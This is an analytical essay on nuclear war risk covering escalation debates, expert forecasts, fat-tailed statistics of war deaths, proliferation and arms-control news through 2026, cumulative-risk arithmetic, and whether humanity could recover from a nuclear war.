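Governments are more likely to pause and bargain if the first explosion kills few people. Participants in all three Carnegie workshops thought the most likely first use was a test or demonstration, and that the United States was unlikely to respond with a nuclear explosion of its own.

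Fear can push a government to launch its nuclear weapons or to hold back, depending partly on whether those weapons would survive an attack. A government that expects them to survive can wait and still retaliate later, but waiting looks more dangerous than launching when an attack would destroy them.

### Can a nuclear war stay limited?

People who think a nuclear war could stay limited point out that each escalation requires an order from someone who would probably suffer from the next one. They argue that after a few explosions, leaders on both sides would know they were close to losing everything, and that no aim in a regional war is worth that. Leaders could also show restraint without talking, by using only small weapons, striking only military targets, or not attacking each other's homeland.

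Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, defend a version of this view for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. After a 15-player war game about Taiwan, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 simulate similar wars about a hundred times under each of several conditions. In the baseline, 2% of the wars ended in an all-out nuclear exchange. When the United States used nuclear weapons early against the invasion force, 13.7% did. In another version, China struck Guam first with nuclear weapons, and the United States sometimes did better by continuing to fight with conventional weapons than by responding with nuclear weapons. Keay and Peters conclude that the United States needs more nuclear weapons suited to a regional war.

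The 2% figure understates the risk that a first strike would lead to an all-out exchange, because it counts all the baseline wars and most of them never turned nuclear. China used nuclear weapons first in about 15% of them and the United States in about 5%, so roughly one in ten of the wars that turned nuclear ended in an all-out exchange. That is close to the result when the scenario included American first use. The method also biases the results towards restraint. One model played both sides, so neither could really misunderstand the other, and its instructions included the theory that the simulations were meant to test.

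One nuclear strike could lead to many even if neither side's leaders were reckless. A limit on the fighting works only if both sides recognise it, and they would have to identify it while working from different information and distrusting what they heard. A strike that one government considers small may look to the other like the start of an attack on its whole arsenal. Nuclear explosions could also destroy the communications that a government needs to learn what has happened, talk to its enemy and order its own forces to stop.

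Much of the disagreement is about whether the steps of escalation are independent. Optimists expect leaders to make a fresh decision at each step, while pessimists expect the first nuclear strike to destroy what they would need to make one, such as working communications or time to think. Suppose a war has a one-in-two chance of continuing at each of four steps. If the chances are independent, the chance of it going through all four is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. But if the first step removes whatever would have stopped the others, nearly every war that goes through the first step goes through the rest, and the chance is close to one in two.

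### What the Carnegie forecasters thought

The Carnegie Endowment tried to measure such disagreements in 2024 with three one-day workshops on US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths.

Participants estimated how likely each crisis was to climb through five further levels:

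1. another 100 deaths
2. a nuclear alert by the adversary
3. nuclear use by the adversary in the region
4. nuclear use by the United States
5. an adversary's nuclear strike on a US state

Participants had to estimate the chance of moving from each level to the next, and could also estimate the chance of skipping levels. They discussed their reasons but kept their numbers private, so that nobody would simply copy someone who seemed confident.

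The participants disagreed too much for the organisers to say which country or type of crisis was the most dangerous. In one crisis involving China, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of reaching the top level were twenty orders of magnitude apart. If that crisis happened once a second, an all-out war would be expected after about 11 seconds by one participant's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Specialists were no more or less worried than the forecasters.

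Some of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. A person who sees a 10% chance at each of the five steps gets one in 100,000 overall, while a person who sees 1% gets one in 10 billion. The organisers also thought that the very smallest estimates all meant roughly that the event was too unlikely to worry about. But the participants disagreed about how all-out war would come about, not just how likely it was. A single sequence of steps typically made up 70 to 75% of the risk in each person's estimates, yet for every crisis at least five different sequences ranked first for someone in the group.

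About two-thirds of the answers were optimistic that a nuclear war could be stopped. In these, a nuclear war was most likely to end after the adversary's regional use, less likely to end after American use, and least likely to reach a US state, which was defined as "all-out" war. An answer with chances of 35%, 33% and 32% would count as optimistic, even though almost one nuclear war in three would then become all-out. Some of the participants' optimism probably concerned wars in which nobody had yet bombed a city, because a nuclear test outside the adversary's own territory counted as nuclear use, and many participants expected the first use to be of that kind. One high-altitude explosion over Alaska would count as "all-out" although it would burn no city.

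The exercise was more useful for finding places to intervene. In theory, blocking the last few steps was the best way to prevent a strike on the United States, but participants struggled to suggest how. Nuclear alerts looked more manageable. The estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45% chance it would do so before another 100 people had died, when leaders might still have time to calm the crisis.

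### How large wars become

There is no record of nuclear wars to settle these disagreements, but there is a long record of other wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people, including some mass killings by governments, such as Stalin's and Mao's. To compare conflicts across centuries, Cirillo and Taleb scaled most of the death tolls to the world population of 2015, so a medieval conflict that killed 1% of humanity counts as 72 million deaths.

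They found very fat tails. Among the large conflicts, the chance that the deaths exceed the cut-off by more than *w* is roughly

(1 + ξ*w*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the fatness of the tail. They estimated ξ at about 1.5. At that value, if some very large number of deaths has a given chance, ten times as many deaths still have more than a fifth of that chance. Above a ξ of 1, the formula has no finite average, because the rare giants add more to it than their rarity takes away. The result did not depend on a few doubtful numbers: when Cirillo and Taleb removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random, ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of trials.

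An infinite average number of deaths is impossible, since no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale before fitting the curve. With *H* for the world population and *L* for the smallest conflict they counted, they replaced each death toll *y* by

*z* = *L* − *H* ln((*H* − *y*)/(*H* − *L*))

The rescaling barely changes the figures for ordinary wars. A war that killed half of the 7.2 billion people alive in 2015 would count as about 5 billion deaths on the new scale instead of 3.6 billion, one that killed 99% would count as about 33 billion, and one that killed everyone would count as infinity. The standard mathematics for unlimited quantities could then be applied to the rescaled figures, and converting the answer back gave a finite average. For conflicts above 145,000 scaled deaths, this "shadow mean" was about 37 million, twice the 18 million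 average of the recorded conflicts. On this reasoning, the historical average is too low because the record contains no examples of the largest wars that could happen.

Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend since 1500 in how often large conflicts started. Wars that killed at least 5 million people, without adjusting for population, were about 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied widely. Seventy years without such a war is therefore poor evidence that the danger has passed.

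They were disputing the idea of a "long peace" since 1945, which the psychologist Steven Pinker had defended in a book on the decline of violence. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, Pinker had already accepted the fat tails and said he had never called a catastrophic war impossible. He argued that war could have become less likely while the worst possible war became worse.

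Other critics objected to Cirillo and Taleb's method. In Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015), the economist Michael Spagat argued that they had assumed one unchanging process behind 2,000 years of wars, from Roman legions to nuclear attacks. If wars with 10 million deaths had changed in 1945 from once a century to once in 500 years, the record of wars would not show the change for hundreds of years. He therefore wanted to consider other evidence, such as trade and democracy. *On the Decline of War* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018) added that Cirillo and Taleb had refused to share their data and had never tested for a break after 1945.

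Tests for such a break give different results depending on what researchers count. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used battle deaths in 95 wars between states and found that the relative peace after 1945 could easily be due to chance. It would have to last about 100 more years to be convincing evidence of a change. Spagat and van Weezel divided deaths by world population, moved the break to 1950, added civil wars, and found a change. Clauset warns that dividing by a fast-growing population nearly always makes war seem to decline. For the ruin test, though, the share of humanity that a war kills is the more relevant measure.

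*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tracks battle deaths year by year from 1946 to 2008. Large wars usually became large because the fighting intensified, not because they began fiercely or lasted unusually long. In each further year of war, the death rate had about a 10% chance of doubling and a 1% chance of rising at least tenfold. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states seemed as likely to intensify as to subside, whatever their size. This counts against the hope that both sides learn from fighting when to stop, though the evidence is thin because the yearly data include only 22 wars between states.

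All of this supports the view that war deaths have fat tails, but we can't use it to estimate the odds that one nuclear strike would lead to many. The only nuclear attacks on record are the two on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons to fire back. Yearly totals are also too coarse to capture a war that might be over in hours, and the deadliest conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed 19% of humanity, so their curve beyond that point is extrapolation. They write that people now have the connections and technology to kill everyone, but their casualty data are not a test of that claim. Nuclear weapons could make the tail fatter by making killing faster, or thinner by frightening leaders into stopping.

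### Smoke and orders

Escalation depends on human decisions, unlike the spread of soot once it reaches the stratosphere. Each further launch requires some people to give an order and others to carry it out, and any of them may refuse, as Stanislav Petrov refused to report an attack.

This makes the ruin test harder to apply, because the test depends on how a system is connected. The atmosphere is always there to carry smoke, whereas escalation spreads through alliances, warning systems and plans for retaliation. These show how a war could spread, but not whether people would let it. Governments can also change these connections before a war starts by protecting their weapons better, keeping fewer of them on alert or giving themselves longer to decide. During a war, escalation stops only if both sides hold back, because either can escalate alone.

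## Proliferation and the build-up of risk over time

The danger of nuclear war also depends on how many governments could start one, and for how many years. The yearly chance of war may rise as more governments acquire nuclear weapons, and even a small yearly chance adds up to a large one over enough years.

### How the weapons spread

Unlike genetically modified plants, nuclear weapons cannot spread by themselves. Each new arsenal needs a government to decide to build it, pay for it over many years and put up with the reaction from abroad.

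Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz counted seven nuclear states after the first 35 years, including India and Israel, and expected the pace to stay about the same. It has been slower, and of today's nine nuclear states, only Pakistan and North Korea have joined since. South Africa also built a few bombs but later dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

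One state's bomb still gives its rivals a reason to want their own. India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and by the end of the month Pakistan claimed to have tested six. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, the political scientist Scott Sagan explains the number as five to match India's and one to answer India's 1974 test. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours suggests in *Nuclear weapons* that an Iranian bomb might prompt other Middle Eastern countries to start programmes. It adds that some officials in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Germany, Turkey, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have recently shown interest in nuclear weapons.

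Such a chain is much easier to interrupt than the spread of a plant, because each step is a government's decision that other governments can try to change. A rival's bomb may not be a state's main motive for building its own. Sagan disputes the common assumption that states want nuclear weapons mainly for military and strategic reasons, and considers other explanations, such as domestic politics and prestige.

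Proliferation is therefore not systemic harm in itself. It matters to the ruin test because it may make a nuclear war more likely, and the smoke from a large war could do systemic harm.

### What has slowed the spread

The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one weapon. To produce the uranium, a government needs an enrichment plant. To produce the plutonium, it needs a reactor and a plant that separates plutonium from the used fuel.

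These plants are hard to hide for long. They need specialised equipment, often from abroad, and satellites or inspectors may find traces of the work. But detection is far from certain, because modern centrifuge plants are much smaller than the first enrichment plants. Iran began building two such plants in secret, and they were exposed in 2002 and 2009. Iran had no bomb at either date, so other governments had time to respond with sanctions and negotiations.

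Most states have also promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) commit to disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty cannot by itself stop a determined government, but it gives inspectors a legal right to inspect and makes a member's secret weapons programme a breach of the treaty.

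Security guarantees reduce the demand for nuclear weapons, because a country that expects the United States to defend it has less need for its own arsenal. *Navigating Disruption in the Global Nuclear Order* (Jaworek, Melamed and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends strengthening these guarantees to allies. It also recommends that nuclear states reassure countries without nuclear weapons that they will not be attacked with them. But alliances can also draw more countries into a war, so guarantees may keep the number of arsenals down while making some regional wars more dangerous.

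### Treaties and inspections in 2026

The NPT is under strain: its members meet every few years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

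The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) remains in force after a failed review conference. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws the narrower lesson that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes. The loss of inspections in Iran is a more direct problem. Iran has not let the IAEA into the bombed sites since the strikes of June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reported that in November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under threat of attack. Other governments could take the strikes as a warning against starting a nuclear weapons programme, or as evidence that they would be safer with a bomb.

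Limits on existing arsenals have also lapsed. The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers. It also provided for short-notice inspections, which Russia halted in 2023 (To Vima, *New START nuclear treaty set to expire raising global concerns*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits on their strategic arsenals for the first time in more than half a century, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted in his *Statement by the Secretary-General* (2026).

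Russia and the United States could still keep to New START's limits after the treaty expired. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to do so informally for another year and that the United States never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said his country would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Donald Trump wants a new treaty, and his officials want it to cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. China refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage and says the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first.

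The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026. They repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. But The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks.

The end of New START matters mainly for how large a nuclear war could be, and so for how much smoke it would produce. The treaty never limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons, but its end could still affect proliferation, because the states that renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT did so partly in exchange for disarmament by the states that kept them.

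### Would more nuclear states mean more caution?

Waltz thought that the slow spread of nuclear weapons could make the world safer. A government that starts a conventional war may hope to win quickly with bearable losses. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, he argued, even a small chance of losing its cities outweighs almost anything it could gain. Leaders do not need to be especially wise to see this, and a small arsenal is enough to deter them. In *Nuclear myths and political realities*, Waltz (1990) called the weapons "a tremendous force for peace" and denied that a failure of deterrence would necessarily lead to Armageddon.

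Waltz's main evidence was the Cold War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for four decades without fighting each other directly. He did not think all proliferation was equally safe. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), he thought more was better as long as the bomb spread slowly.

Sagan answered Waltz in a book-length debate first published in 1995. He argued that Waltz was describing the choices of sensible statesmen, but that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies handle the weapons, and these have their own routines and interests and may hide mistakes. For deterrence to work, states must not attack a rival's arsenal while it is still small, must build weapons that can survive an attack, and must prevent accidental or unauthorised launches. Sagan argued that military organisations could fail at each of these, especially in new nuclear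 states where soldiers have a large role in politics.

His evidence comes largely from accidents and near misses, including some during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. 80,000 Hours lists several events of this kind. In that crisis the captain of a Soviet submarine, cut off from radio contact, thought war might have begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, refused to agree. In January 1961 two nuclear bombs fell from an American aircraft over North Carolina, and five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. In 1995 radar operators in Russia mistook a research rocket for an American missile, although Norway had announced the launch, because the message had not reached them. (The rocket was studying the northern lights.)

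Nobody died in a nuclear explosion in any of these cases, so Waltz's supporters can say that the last safeguard held. But the two countries with the most money and experience came close to disaster, which makes it hard to assume that every new nuclear state will do better.

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil in Kashmir, and the fighting killed hundreds of soldiers on each side. In a passage quoted in South Asian Voices' *Quote of the Week*, Sagan wrote that the prediction of stable deterrence had not been accurate in South Asia. Waltz thought the important fact was that the war had stayed small. The war supports Sagan's view that nuclear states can fight each other, but also Waltz's view that they can stop before the fighting grows.

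In his debate with Sagan over nuclear proliferation, Waltz could accept an occasional failure if it stayed limited and if nuclear weapons prevented enough conventional wars in the meantime. He would have to be right every time only about failures that end in ruin. Arms Control Wonk therefore overstates the point when it calls the debate "completely unfair" because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time.

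More nuclear states also mean more relationships that could go wrong. With *k* nuclear states there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so the present nine form 36 and a tenth would make it 45. Most pairs have no serious quarrel, and one new arsenal in a hostile region may matter more than several elsewhere. The experts surveyed for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) leaned towards Sagan's view of proliferation. The median expert thought that an Iranian bomb by 2030 would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by half, and that a non-state group with nuclear weapons would double it.

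### From a yearly risk to a century

The formula for repeated exposure to ruin also works for nuclear events that fall short of ruin, as long as the chance *p* is the same every year and a quiet year makes the next one neither safer nor more dangerous. The chance of at least one event in *n* years is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance of at least one event in a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is less than the 100% you get by adding up the yearly risks, because some possible centuries contain more than one event and others contain none.

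The record since 1945 is weak evidence about which of these rates is closer to the truth. If the risk of a nuclear attack had been 1% a year, the chance of going the 81 years since Nagasaki without one would have been about 44%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 92%. The record is only about twice as likely under the lower rate, so people who agree on the history can still disagree tenfold about the risk.

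### What the forecasts imply

Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answers were 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. A separate sample of 401 members of the American public gave 10%.

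The participants answered between March and May 2024, about 21 years before the deadline. If *P* is the chance over those 21 years, the equivalent constant yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/21). Putting that yearly chance into the formula above gives the chance over a century.

| | By 2045 | Per year | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, median | 5% | 0.24% | 22% |
| Experts, middle half of answers | 1 to 18.5% | 0.05 to 0.97% | 5 to 62% |
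| Superforecasters, median | 1% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, middle half of answers | 0.15 to 2.3% | 0.007 to 0.11% | 0.7 to 11% |

The last column is an extrapolation, since nobody in the survey gave a forecast for the whole century. It assumes that the risk is the same each year and independent between years. An earlier tournament gives some support for the constant rate. In 2022, 12 experts estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Their medians of 1%, 3.4% and 8% work out at 0.11 or 0.12% a year. The 88 superforecasters' estimates work out at about half that rate, again with little change between the dates.

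Uncertainty about the rate also lowers a forecaster's total for the century. Suppose an expert puts the risk by 2045 at 5% because she sees a one-in-four chance that the world is dangerous, with a 20% risk by that date, and a three-in-four chance that it is safe. Her risk over a century is then about 16%, rather than the 22% she would get if she were certain of the lower rate, because the extra years add nothing if the world is safe.

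None of these groups has a proven record on such questions. Williams and colleagues point out that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that could be checked within six months. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 security specialists, whose median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the next ten years. No attack occurred, but their median estimate had already implied an 80% chance of that outcome.

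### When repeated risk leads to ruin

At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one event passes 99% within 500 years. That near-certainty applies only to the event being estimated, which in the 2024 survey is at least 10 million deaths, not the destruction of humanity. Ten million deaths would be an enormous crime or accident, but would amount to about one person in 800. The Second World War killed roughly eight times as many people, and humanity recovered.

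80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20 to 50%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) from nuclear war in that period at around 0.01%. The other estimates it found range from 0.005% to 1%. Its own figures imply thousands of nuclear wars for every one that causes an existential catastrophe. A risk of 0.01% a century is about one in a million a year, and at that rate it would take almost 700,000 years for the cumulative risk to reach 50%. Whether such a low estimate is justified depends on how well survivors could recover.

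Even this tiny risk would eventually make ruin certain if it stayed constant forever, but it could fall over time. If a yearly risk of ruin began at 1% and fell by a fiftieth every year, the total chance of ruin over all future time would be about 39%. If it halved every year, the total would be about 2%.

If the yearly risk declines too slowly, the total risk still approaches certainty. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 this year, 1 in 101 next year, 1 in 102 the year after, and so on. The yearly risk falls towards zero, but the chance of surviving *n* years is 99/(99 + *n*), which is about 50% after a century and 1% after ten thousand years. The total risk stays below certainty only if the yearly risks shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

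One round of reforms would not achieve that. Williams and colleagues described six policies, including a secure crisis network linking all nuclear-armed states and reviews of each state's safeguards against accidental use. The median expert thought the six together would halve the risk of a catastrophe by 2045. If that reduction lasted, the experts' estimate of the risk over a century would fall from 22% to about 11%, but the risk would keep accumulating at the lower rate. The experts gave the two most popular policies, the crisis network and the reviews, a 15% chance each of being put into practice.

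## Whether humanity could recover from a nuclear war

A nuclear war counts as ruin only if humanity can never recover from it. The death toll alone doesn't determine whether humanity can recover, because that depends on who survives and what they and their descendants can still do.

### Four outcomes

People who warn about nuclear war often run together four outcomes, some of them far more final than others.

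| Outcome | What happens | Is it ruin? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death | Millions or billions die, but some states and markets keep working | No |
| Collapse of states and trade | Governments and supplies of food, water and power fail almost everywhere | Only if it is permanent |
| Permanent loss of civilisation | People survive but never rebuild | Yes, for civilisation |
| Extinction | Nobody survives | Yes |

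The answers in the last column apply to humanity as a whole. A country that loses its cities and government may never be re-established, which would be ruin for that country but not for everyone else.

A nuclear war that killed billions of people would not necessarily prevent humanity from recovering. If the war and the famine after it killed 5 billion people, about 3 billion would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 1960. Even a million survivors could repopulate the world in time. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would reach 8 billion in about 900 years. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the rate before industrialization, it would take about 9,000 years, or 3% of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

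In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls both kinds of ruin existential catastrophes. The philosopher Derek Parfit, like Taleb, thought that losing everyone would be far worse than losing almost everyone. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* gives this view as a reason to study recovery.

Some people dislike ranking disasters in this way. *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022), an essay from a research fellowship on existential risk, warns that talk of "unimportant" small nuclear wars could numb people and weaken the taboo on using the weapons. That worry about language is fair, but calling a war less than ruin doesn't make it tolerable. The war is still subject to the ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, in which billions of deaths are an enormous harm.

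### Toon's range and the asteroid

Brian Toon, one of the five scientists who introduced the idea of nuclear winter in 1983, lectured on it at Stanford University in October 2026. In his abstract, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), he notes that estimates of the deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth. He writes that the explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as the fallout. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could together wreck farming worldwide and kill ten times as many people as the explosions, which approaches the whole population.

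The last step matters most and has the weakest support. Toon himself says that deaths from blast and burns are relatively easy to compute, while deaths from environmental change are hard to predict. He also combines deaths from the changed climate and from the breakdown of society into one figure, so it is unclear how many people would die because crops froze and how many because governments or markets failed. A death toll approaching the whole population is also very different from extinction, since about 80 million people would be left if 99% died.

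Toon compares nuclear winter with the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago, which wiped out about 75% of known species. He describes the impact's effects as physically similar but more extreme, and they were probably much more extreme. When Charles Bardeen and colleagues simulated the aftermath in 2017, they used about 15,000 teragrams of soot, a hundred times as much as in the largest nuclear scenario. The impact shows that a darkened sky can kill off species all over the planet, but not that a hundredth of the soot would do so. Hardly any land animals heavier than about 25 kilograms survived, which seems a bad sign for a species of our size, but unlike those animals, humans can fish from boats and store grain.

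### Failures that spread without smoke

Nuclear weapons could also harm distant countries through the economy. In *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nick Ritchie of the University of York brings together research on how societies fail. The systems that supply food, water, energy, trade, finance and government now depend closely on one another, and their designers have put efficiency ahead of resilience. He argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could therefore cause failures far from any explosion.

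In such a cascade, a power cut could stop water pumps and card payments, and a diesel shortage could stop tractors and the lorries that deliver food. Prices would soar, and governments would have to deal with everything at once while their own communications were failing. Ritchie wants governments to make these systems more resilient as well as try to prevent nuclear use.

Cremades (2026) and his co-authors ranked the top 15 emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophes in the journal One Earth. Cascading failures of food systems came third, and the collapse of trade networks after the destruction of key hubs came eleventh. The ranking reflects experts' concerns but doesn't measure how far a cascade would go. Old economic studies are still the best evidence on that.

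According to *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025), researchers published more than 30 studies of the economic effects of nuclear war between the 1950s and the 1980s. Much of this work treated recovery as a race to restart production before survivors used up the remaining food, fuel and other supplies.

Most of the studies expected the survivors to rebuild the economy. In 1973 the economists Dresch and Baum estimated that after a 500-megaton attack, the equivalent of more than 30,000 Hiroshima bombs, American output could return to 80% of its pre-attack level within nine years. A government-commissioned review in 1987 concluded that recovery from even a large nuclear war could take only a few years. But most of these researchers assumed that property rights, law enforcement and markets would still work after the attack, which is a large part of what they needed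 to show.

Other researchers thought a few bottlenecks would hold back the economy. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that an attack on oil refineries by ten missiles with several warheads each would destroy about two-thirds of the country's refining capacity. It thought nobody could calculate whether the economy would fully recover, because existing models did not capture how industries depend on one another. A 1982 Cato Institute report suggested that recovery would take 40 or 50 years, if it was possible at all, and warned that banks could collapse as loans went unpaid and records disappeared.

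The bleakest forecast came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1987. Its researchers modelled the links between industries, and their scenarios included a strike with 240 weapons on the American energy industry. They found that attacks on bottlenecks such as refineries could disrupt transport and production so badly that most Americans would starve and the survivors would live at a "near-medieval" level for decades. This outcome would not require a nuclear winter, and it would take far fewer weapons than the largest famine scenario. Because the forecast covers one country over decades, it describes a collapse rather than a permanent loss.

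Nobody has done a comprehensive study of this kind for today's economy. About 70% of international trade now runs through supply chains that cross several countries, and many firms keep little in stock. New York, London, Shanghai and Seoul are major financial centres in countries that have nuclear weapons or rely on American ones for protection. Digital backups help banks survive small shocks, but they need electricity and telecommunications. Stoutland and colleagues found little modelling of how a nuclear war would affect countries that were not attacked, although those countries matter most for whether the harm is systemic.

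### Why survivors might rebuild

Ord puts the chance that nuclear war ends humanity within a century at about one in 1,000, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). That is ten times the estimate from 80,000 Hours. If the chance of nuclear war is 20 to 50%, as 80,000 Hours estimates, Ord's figure implies that between one in 500 and one in 200 nuclear wars would end humanity.

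Ord accepts that billions might starve, but thinks people could plant crops that tolerate cold or farm algae, according to Shortform's *The Threat of Nuclear War Has Us on the Precipice*. He also thinks a permanent collapse is unlikely because of places like New Zealand and south-eastern Australia. Nobody is likely to target them, and the surrounding sea would protect them from the worst of the cooling. (The passage appears in *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*.) By 2024, in *The Precipice revisited*, Ord thought the risk of nuclear war had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

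Luisa Rodriguez, who has researched civilisational collapse for several organisations, examined in more detail whether the survivors of different disasters would die out within about a generation. Rodriguez set aside how likely each disaster was.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
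| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage, a worse nuclear winter, biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. The explosions alone would leave far more people alive than that. In *Updated estimates of the severity of a nuclear war*, she calculated that a war between the United States and Russia would kill about 51 million people directly, with a range of 30 to 75 million. Toon's figure is in the hundreds of millions.

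In the 90% case, people would first live on what was left in shops and grain stores. Rodriguez thinks these supplies would last from about a year to more than a decade, but probably closer to a year because people would fight over them. She expects the fighting and hunger to continue until the remaining food could support the survivors, who might by then number from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. In the models she cites, a US-Russian war cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30 °C and the Southern Hemisphere by 5 to 10 °C. Farming might therefore continue in Australia and New Zealand, and possibly in South America and Central Africa. Elsewhere, for up to a decade, survivors would have to fish or produce food in ways that don't depend on warmth and regular rain.

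Survivors would also need to know how to feed themselves. Members of the Franklin expedition, stranded in the Arctic with good equipment, slowly died because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved expeditions like this one and found almost all of it. Between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, though not all of them live where crops would still grow.

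Fallout would not reach everyone either. A 1983 study found that a 10,000-megaton war would spread lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. American and Russian arsenals now hold about 2,500 megatons, so Rodriguez scaled the area down to 7.5%. That area could still contain an enormous number of people, since 95% of humanity lives on a tenth of the land. Abandoned nuclear reactors might also melt down, but Australia has only one.

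Her most general argument is about numbers. Humanity dies out only if every group of survivors does. If there are *k* groups and each has an independent chance *q* of dying out, the chance that all of them do is

*q*ᵏ

Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is then 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. The chance rises to 45% if the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, and to 92% if they live in eight groups of a million. Rodriguez doesn't believe that groups so large would be so likely to die out.

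The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a winter that no region escapes, the chance of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges this problem, and also says that her estimates of leftover supplies rely on particularly poor sources and that she spent only two or three hours on some of the main questions. She counts 100 to 1,000 people as enough to repopulate the Earth, whereas *Is nuclear deterrence worth extinction risk?* gives a range of 150 to 40,000. Needing 40,000 people would hardly matter if 90% of the population died, but if 99.99% died, recovery could depend heavily on whether scattered survivors found one another.

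### RAND's attempt to kill everyone

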